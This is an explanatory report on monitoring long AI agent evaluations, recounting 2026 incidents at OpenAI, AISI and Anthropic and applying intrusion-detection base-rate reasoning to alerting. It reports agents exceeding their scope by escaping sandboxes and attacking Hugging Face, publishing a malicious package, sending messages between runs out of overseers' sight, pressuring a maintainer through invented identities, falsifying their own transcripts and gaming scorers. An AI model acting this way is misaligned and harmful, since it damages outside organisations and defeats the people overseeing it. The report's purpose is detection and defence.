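# Telemetry and anomaly detection for long-running agent evaluations

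## What is a long-running agent evaluation, and what needs watching?

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model works on a task by itself. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes or uses up its budget. A model working this way is called an agent, and one attempt by an agent at a task is called a run. AI developers and outside testers use these evaluations to find out what a model can do, including things nobody wants it to do outside a test, such as breaking into a company's network. Some runs now last longer than a day, and evaluators start hundreds or thousands of them, so nobody reads them as they happen. Evaluators instead rely on telemetry, the measurements that software records automatically during a run, and on anomaly detection, which means searching those measurements for runs that look unusual.

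### One run from start to finish

The capture-the-flag exercise is a common format in cybersecurity testing. The agent has to find a piece of secret text, called the flag. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a small example in the documentation for Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The agent has two tools. One runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and the other runs Python code. Both work inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the agent should stay inside. A scorer passes the run if the agent's submitted answer contains the flag.

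The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and carries out its actions. It sends the task description to the model, which returns written reasoning, called its chain of thought, and a tool call, such as a request to run a command or fetch a page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, and the loop repeats. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this pattern in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude agents broke into real systems during tests. The agents alternated between reasoning and tool calls with no human turns in between. The transcript is the ordered record of prompts, reasoning, calls and results.

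Evaluators can collect telemetry at two points in this loop with almost no extra work, because the text already passes through them. At the model interface, where the harness and model exchange text, software can log the reasoning, response times, errors and number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In the harness, it can log every tool call and its result.

Neither point covers what a command does once it is running. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles tool calls in the evaluation's main process, while shell commands and Python code run in the sandbox. The harness therefore has the command and the text it returned. But a command can start a program that starts others, and some of these may still be running after the harness receives that text. The third collection point is the sandbox's operating system, which is the place to record files, logins, and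 the process tree (which program started which).

The fourth thing to watch is the network boundary. Some evaluations should have no egress traffic (traffic that leaves the sandbox or the evaluator's systems), but many tasks need a little. Any permitted route out is also a convenient place to measure traffic. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes a setup with limited access. Each run had its own container (a walled-off environment on a shared machine) with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from an internal copy of the public collections, so containers didn't need to contact the public ones. Some workloads could also reach web content through a centrally controlled cache. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities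 into cheap reusable tools, gave its agents unrestricted internet access through a proxy that tracked their use of it.

The last thing to watch is the cloud account that owns the machines. Its logs can record new machines, credential use and permission changes. An agent that stays in its sandbox has no reason to use this account, so agent activity there suggests that it has left the sandbox. OpenAI's response in July 2026 began with an alert about unusual identity-related calls.

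A run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. AISI's Inspect lets evaluators cap messages, tokens, time, working time and cost. AISI's *inspect ai.util* defines working time as clock time minus waiting, for example before a retry when the model's provider is limiting requests. After the run ends, a scorer grades it. Anthropic's engineering guidance distinguishes the outcome from the transcript. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even a check on the outcome can miss how the agent reached it. The scorer in AISI's small example would pass a run that got the flag by a route nobody intended.

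Real evaluations repeat this many times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the independent evaluator METR, describes six runs per task and about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these runs take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and METR has to restart some of them. Afterwards, language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers check the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. This review happens after the runs have finished, whereas live monitoring means checking a run while someone can still stop it.

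### How long, and how many

METR's "time horizon" measures how long a human expert takes on tasks at the difficulty where the agent succeeds half the time. It is easily mistaken for the agent's own running time, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks the agent completes. To find how many hours agents spend, one has to look at individual evaluations.

The most recent figures come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports how long they took. Many research benchmarks stop far sooner. *A²E* (2026), which presents an agent-auditing engine, lists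 the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of 89 command-line tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) doubled its benchmark's one-hour cap because the original cap disproportionately cut off the slowest models.

| Evaluation | Time per run | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes | limit, varying by task |
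| Vulnerability reproduction | 2 hours | limit |
| *Agent in a Bottle* | 10 hours | limit, alongside 5 million tokens |
| Claude runs in Anthropic's incidents | roughly 10 to 34 hours | active work |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | median time to solve |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | median time to solve |

The median GPT-6 Astra run would outlast five eight-hour shifts of a human observer.

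Evaluators have a good reason to allow longer runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the failure may reflect the budget more than the model. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14 (at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's 50%). AISI has tested the link with human working time only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and a larger budget did not improve results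 on a health benchmark. Still, long, expensive runs are becoming normal in the fields where an agent can do the most damage, and an evaluator who stops one early to be safe may lose the result.

The number of agents in an evaluation has also grown. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of these agents had joined an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI meant to keep every agent isolated. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, each extremely long. They spent roughly $400,000 on model usage and had to delegate much of the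 reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Anthropic searched a far larger set, about 481 million transcripts, for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read just the flagged transcripts. Reading them one at a time could also miss what passed between runs, which is what made the OpenAI case unusual.

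### Normal, abnormal and harmful

When no one is reading a run, a monitoring system needs a baseline, which is the range of values seen in comparable normal runs. An anomaly is a departure from that baseline, and it may or may not be harmful. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median. Any reasonable baseline would make that run an anomaly, even though it solved the task. The baseline must come from comparable runs because one drawn from GPT-6 Astra would have made even GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run look suspiciously short.

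Two rates describe a detector's false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real problems. A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Anthropic's first pass flagged about 2% of the transcripts. In the second pass, Claude reviewed all 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. The first pass was only a coarse filter for internet access, but as an alarm for serious incidents, its precision would have been around one in a million.

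Detection lag is the time from an agent's first unwanted action to someone recognising it. Lag hardly matters for a wrong score, because an evaluator can rescore the run a week later, but it matters a great deal for an intrusion. OpenAI's agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, which is less time than many single runs now take.

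### Four things to catch

The most common problem is a run that breaks or gets stuck in a loop. In a preliminary run for *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, the smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk, and the researchers then limited how much a run could write. Sometimes the task itself is faulty. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online files, but it had no internet access to fetch them. Runs like these waste money and distort the results, since an impossible task counts as a failure of the model. On their own, they seldom harm outsiders.

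Cheating, which researchers often call reward hacking, means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Wijk and colleagues report that agents in the July experiments found a general way to produce the flags without breaking into the target software. Cheating also distorts the measurement, but in the other direction, by making a model look more capable than it is.

An evaluation's scope is the set of targets, actions and networks it permits. Actions outside the scope are the most likely to harm outsiders. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a less serious breach, one of the first things OpenAI's agents reached on the public internet was an open-source project's bug-tracking page, which may give away a solution but harms nobody.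 A detector can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones only if someone has written the scope down. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not state which systems were in scope, and they told the model that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration.

The fourth problem is that agents may tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Those transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the figure is weak evidence about runs in general. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents. Tampering directly undermines the measurement, but harms outsiders only indirectly,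 by hiding other actions from people who might have stopped them. It is the best reason to collect telemetry at several points, since a false transcript may still conflict with the network log.

Broken runs need watching even though they seem the least harmful of these, because they can lead to serious harm. In the July case, the agents that looked for cheats usually had impossible tasks, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to learn how the scorer worked. An alert that a task could not be solved would have concerned only the quality of a benchmark, but it would have come before any outsider was involved.

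## How were the evaluation incidents of 2026 noticed?

During 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic attacked or tried to attack real organisations. All three evaluators, and Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's agents, have described how they found out. Some warnings reached a person within about a day of the first unwanted action, while other incidents went unnoticed for months. Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the independent review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The times (all in UTC) come mostly from logs, so they are probably more reliable than the organisations' explanations.

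### OpenAI's early warnings

The first warnings at OpenAI came from training runs rather than evaluations. Its agents installed software through an internal package service called Artifactory. OpenAI dates the first stray file an agent wrote there to April 20. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. On May 26, at 18:24, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board.

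Someone saw the internet access almost as soon as it began, so the detection lag was short. But the access continued, and by June 4 agents could send requests through Artifactory to any outside address they chose. OpenAI describes no response to what the team saw, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The next warning came a month later. On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The following day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

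OpenAI gives no reason for this decision. The activity probably looked normal once responders had traced it to a hacking evaluation. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep from one of them is less surprising than the same sweep from an accountant's laptop. But knowing where the activity came from did not establish that it was in scope. Many other workloads used Artifactory, which was not a target in the exercise, and the evaluation gave nobody permission to attack it.

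Early on June 29, agents ran their own code inside Artifactory for the first time. They kept their access until late on July 4, when the volume of their activity made the service unavailable. Monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6. The port-sweep alert had led responders to the agents a week earlier, but only the outage made them act. An outage is much harder to ignore because it stops other people's work.

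According to OpenAI, the people leading the response still did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had seen it on June 27. OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a software flaw. It reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, removed the credential the agents had shared, and restricted the requests they could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

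IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a member of the IANS faculty, who argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still added no monitoring to catch them doing it again. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence". The measures OpenAI lists for July 5 and 6 support the complaint about monitoring, because they are all barriers, which give no warning when an agent finds a way around them. At 12:56 on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. An alert on failed attempts could have shown OpenAI that the problem was still there, about 35 hours before the agents succeeded.

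It is less clear that stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An earlier stop might have led responders to examine Artifactory eight days sooner, but the agents escaped in July through a different flaw, which was unknown at the time. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and cancelling one evaluation would not have undone that training. Treating the message board as a problem in its own right was a better opportunity, because the board connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, and fixing the software flaw did not stop agents from looking for another place to leave notes.

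### OpenAI finds out about its own attack

By 00:06 on July 8, about a day at most after the evaluations resumed, agents had reached the public internet again. They started a new message board that afternoon. At 04:38 on July 11 they obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, and by 16:07 they were running commands there. OpenAI did not notice any of these events as they happened.

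Activity on the message board peaked on July 11 and dropped sharply towards the end of July 13, although OpenAI had not intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had stopped early on July 12, including a large share of two batches with different start times, but could not explain why. Someone watching only the volume of activity might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

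On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, and said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach by investigating an alert raised at 12:03 on July 19. A monitoring tool had detected unusual calls to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events behind the breach.

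Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They had also taken control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

Nobody had yet connected any of this to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had found the same outside account, and the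 network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, in its own investigation, and each company had held part of the evidence for days.

By July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of research models, but on July 29 they found another, little-used version still running and shut it down.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. It found the breach by correlating several signals, not from any single alert.

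Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on July 27. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face could not have seen all of these as they happened, because the agents first took over a machine elsewhere and used it as their base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, with 7,677 of the actions (44%) on July 11, the day the agents got inside. The last recovered action came on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. This was just under 58 hours after the first disclosure of internal data, so Hugging Face's detection lag was shorter than that.

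Hugging Face could have responded even sooner. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* reports that several security systems had seen unusual activity and that Hugging Face's AI tools had combined it into a coherent signal, but that the signal was not rated high enough to wake the response team in time. Recorded Future sells products for this problem, so it has a reason to stress it. Its account also differs from noze's, which attributes the failure to the correlation itself. Both agree that the alerts should have had a higher priority, and the remedy Hugging Face announced on July 16 fits that reading, since a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

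The early signs were also individually weak. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, writes for the training organisation SANS that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. A rule that checks such probes one at a time will pass them all, even when an attacker makes thousands of attempts.

July 11 was a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends. With so few cases, this could be coincidence, but agents keep working on weekends, when most of the staff who might recognise a problem are at home.

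Much of Hugging Face's detailed record came from the agents' own logs, some of which its responders retrieved from the outside machine while stopping the intrusion. The logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later identified. Commercial AI models refused to help at first because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours work that usually takes days.

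The two companies' reconstructions do not match exactly. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, agents were running commands with full control of the outside machine from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's first confirmed instance is at 11:34. This difference of about seven and a half hours hardly matters for a lag of eleven days, but it matters more for Hugging Face's lag of 58 hours.

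### AISI: an alert on the fourth day

AISI's case began less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared two simulated networks using a total of 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so an alarm for internet access would have gone off in normal runs too, without indicating a problem.

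Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

AISI got its first signal on the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, terminated all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had on July 19, but its response still came about three days after the first unsanctioned action.

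The agent had invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer, who was outside AISI, had already recognised the code as malicious and refused it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. In a related attempt, a member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

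In one respect, the maintainer had an easier job than someone monitoring the evaluation, because the proposal arrived as a single item that needed a decision, in a project the maintainer knew well. An AISI employee would have had to pick it out of 122 long transcripts. But the maintainer's refusal protected only the project, and AISI learned about the code from its own review after the Tor alert.

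That alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, which it had turned to after running into restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. If it had kept using ordinary connections, a general security tool might well have recorded only permitted web traffic. AISI says its monitoring caught the activity after the fact because it was not designed to monitor the evaluation in real time.

Three days was long enough for one run to affect others. An agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. As in the OpenAI case, tasks that looked impossible contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

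### Anthropic: incidents found in old transcripts

No alarm went off in any of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began looking for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic started its review, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest had occurred in April, at least 85 days before.

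Anthropic contacted all three affected organisations on July 27 and reached two, which had not detected the activity either. One of the three was a security company. This suggests that evaluators cannot rely on the people affected to tell them about serious problems.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. The removal did not lead anyone back to the evaluation. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, still did not know that the environment had internet access. The PyPI team learned what had happened when Anthropic told them.

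The transcripts had contained fairly plain evidence. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, which was the best behaviour in the three incidents, but it did not alert anyone. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

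The fourth incident was older than the others and took longer to find. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says its July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling a complete set of files for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. According to Anthropic's summary, the model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A harness could alert a person when an agent tries to quit, but apparently nobody was alerted in this run.

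### METR checks its own runs

After these disclosures, METR also searched its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, since Anthropic's much larger first search missed an incident because it did not include the right transcripts.

The same METR post describes a different detection failure, which involved outside attackers rather than agents under test. In March 2026, the attackers stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR missed this partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and regularly produce strange errors, many of them spurious. The usage dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that the model's provider had rejected for exceeding its limits, and because the credits were free, spending had no natural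 ceiling. An agent using far more than it should would have been hard to spot for the same reasons.

METR learned of two further problems from outsiders in May. Someone tipped it off that hackers were targeting it, and an independent security researcher reported a flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign that the hackers had used the flaw.

### Detection lags compared

Agents may continue after someone recognises the problem, so the table also gives the time from the same first action until someone stopped the activity.

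| Case | First unwanted action | What drew attention | Time to recognition | Time until someone stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access through Artifactory | May 26 | a team's own observation | around the same time | 40 days |
| OpenAI: takeover of Artifactory | June 26 | port-sweep alert, then an outage | about 1 day for the misuse, 9 for the administrator access | 9 days |
| OpenAI: second escape, leading to the Hugging Face breach | July 8 | alert on identity calls | 11.5 days, and about 12 to make the link with Hugging Face | just under 12 days |
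| The same breach, seen from Hugging Face | July 11 | several security signals combined | under 58 hours | about 58 hours |
| AISI | July 25 | alert on Tor traffic | about 3 days | within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | April (earliest) | transcript review after OpenAI's disclosure | about 3 to 4 months for the earliest | the runs had already ended |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | gathering transcripts for METR | 6 to 8 months | the run had already ended |

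Recognition was fastest in the two OpenAI cases where the agents then continued for days or weeks. A faster detector would have made little difference there, because people already had the information and did not act on it. At AISI, by contrast, nearly all the delay came before the alert.

The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so the lags look shorter than they are. Anthropic's January incident has a lag of six to eight months because its staff found it in August. If a similar incident happened in January and nobody has found it, its lag is already longer than any in the table and still growing. We can't correct for this without knowing how many such incidents exist.

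The known cases are also probably easier to notice than most. The agents overloaded a service, used an anonymity network or set off a security tool, and Anthropic looked for incidents only after another company had made headlines. An agent that quietly read something it shouldn't have and then finished its task would have produced none of these signals. Even in the closely studied OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues warn that their data left out a small part of the agents' communication and activity.

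The known incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found incidents in six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. The gap mostly reflects differences in test conditions and in what each organization counted. AISI gave every agent internet access and a difficult task, reviewed every run, and counted each unsanctioned action. Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems, across a large collection of evaluations in which most environments had no internet connection.

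Anthropic's later and much wider scan found no other incidents as serious, which is the best evidence so far that Anthropic has not missed many of the same type. But because the scan started from signs of internet access, it could have missed an agent that did damage only inside the evaluator's own network, as OpenAI's agents did for part of July 19. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

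## What does intrusion detection teach about rare events?

Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006. Security teams have faced a similar problem for decades, because nearly all activity on a computer network is harmless. Intrusion detection is the automated search for attackers in records of computer activity, and research on it began around 1980. Many of its methods apply to agent evaluations, as do its shortcomings.

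### Known patterns and learned baselines

Signature-based detection compares activity with patterns of known threats. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a log entry showing that a machine's auditing has been disabled. In an agent evaluation, a signature might be any connection from a test machine to Tor, the anonymity network involved in AISI's alert.

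Signatures take little compute to check, and a match shows a reviewer roughly what happened. They are largely ineffective against attacks that nobody has written a pattern for, and they miss many variants of known attacks. Simple signature detectors also check each record without reference to earlier ones, so they miss attacks made up of innocent-looking steps, such as the weak probes before the Hugging Face breach.

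Anomaly-based detection instead compares activity with normal behaviour. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so statistics on ordinary use should expose the intruder. The detector builds a baseline by observing a user, machine or network for a training period, usually days or weeks, and then flags large departures from it. In an example from Scarfone and Mell, web activity normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the detector raises an alert when the share rises well above that.

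Anomaly detection can catch previously unseen attacks but depends heavily on the training period. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files may not run during training, in which case the detector will raise a false alarm when it does run. If an attacker is already active during training, the attack becomes part of the baseline for normal behaviour, which Scarfone and Mell describe as a common problem. A fixed baseline goes out of date, while one that updates itself can gradually come to include malicious behaviour. Analysts often struggle to work out why the detector raised an alert, since many events may have contributed to it.

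An anomaly detector also misses harm that looks ordinary. If an agent has used the same command to read hundreds of files, one forbidden read would barely change the statistics.

Most products combine the two methods. Scarfone and Mell's NIST guide is still current, although it is older than AI agents of this kind. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but eventually retired the draft because the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies and threats.

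### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An evaluator can't work out from these rates alone what fraction of alerts will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad.

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. The share of all runs that are bad and flagged is b × d. The share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first of these divided by the total:

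precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At AISI, 10 of 122 runs were bad. The detector would be expected to catch 9.5 of them and flag 1.1 of the 112 harmless runs, so about 89% of its alerts would be real. In Anthropic's review, it would be expected to catch 5.7 of the six bad runs and flag 1,410 of the 141,000 harmless ones, so about 0.4% of its alerts, or roughly one in 250, would be real.

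| Runs | Total | Bad | Expected real alerts | Expected false alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 89% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 96% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 74% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Anthropic, first review | 141,006 | 6 | 5.7 | 1,410 | 0.4% |

Every row uses the same detector. It would seem excellent to someone who tested it only on Mythos 5, but all of its alarms on the other five models would be false.

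Both base rates are uncertain, partly because the bad runs are not independent. Later agents at AISI reused what an earlier agent had left behind, and four of Anthropic's six bad runs attacked the same company. But the large difference in precision doesn't depend on the exact rates. Halving AISI's base rate would still give a precision of about 80%, and doubling Anthropic's would raise its precision only to 0.8%.

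Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to computer security in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that has a million audit records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions.

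With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, this installation gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only around 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion. At one in 100,000, it gets about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that rate, the share of real alarms falls only slightly, to 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

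In Anthropic's runs, too, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 0.4%, even if it caught every real event. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 25,000.

Axelsson compared published test results with this standard, and all the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to the target, but in a US military-funded test, signature detectors caught far fewer new attacks than known ones. Their false alarms did not increase, possibly because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same. These results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products, but the formula still applies.

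Rarity also makes a detector's overall accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, almost useless here. A detector that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.996% of Anthropic's runs.

Whether a precision of 0.4% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. In a review of finished runs, the detector would reduce the number of transcripts to read from 141,006 to about 1,416. At an hour each, one person could read them in less than nine months, and a small team in a few weeks. If every alert stopped a run or woke someone at night, the same detector would be unusable.

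A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If another detector with the same 95% and 1% rates examined only the flagged runs, about 20 would remain flagged, of which five would be real. This assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that read the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a harmless exercise because it contains alarming language. A check based on different evidence, such as the network log, is more likely to come close to the calculated result.

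### Long runs produce more false alarms

The calculation so far assumes one verdict per run. A live monitor might instead check every tool call, making thousands of judgments, any of which could be wrong.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per call, ten times lower than the rate above, a harmless call has a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance that 5,000 harmless calls all pass is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. A harmless run of that length therefore has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm, and on average it has five. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run to 1%, the evaluator would need a false-positive rate of about one in 500,000 calls.

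Judging individual calls also lowers precision. Suppose each of AISI's 122 runs had 5,000 calls, and each of the 19 unsanctioned actions took a single call. A detector that caught 95% of them would produce 18 true alerts and about 610 false ones, for a precision of 3%. A detector that judged whole runs could reach a precision of 89% on the same evaluation. Axelsson acknowledged a similar difficulty with using ten records as the unit, since different detectors and intrusions require different amounts of data.

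These figures assume that false alarms occur independently, but in practice they probably cluster. An agent that legitimately uses an unusual tool may set off the same rule hundreds of times, while other runs set off none. Clustering would leave the average at five false alarms per run but concentrate them in fewer runs. Clustered alarms are easier to manage because a reviewer can dismiss a hundred copies of one alert together.

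Long runs also give the detector more chances to catch an agent that keeps misbehaving. If a detector catches only 20% of bad calls, an agent that makes 20 of them has about a 99% chance of setting it off at least once. This assumes that each detection is independent, which is even more doubtful here because a detector that misses one bad call will often miss the next for the same reason.

An evaluator could wait for several flags before alerting anyone. With five false flags expected in a 5,000-call run, requiring 12 would reduce false alarms to about 0.5% of harmless runs, again assuming independence. But a single call can publish a malicious package or delete a company's records, and a detector that waits for 12 flags would usually miss a run with only one such action. Counting flags makes sense for behaviour that builds up, such as repeated probing. Actions that can do serious harm at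 once need their own rules, precise enough that an evaluator can act on a single match.

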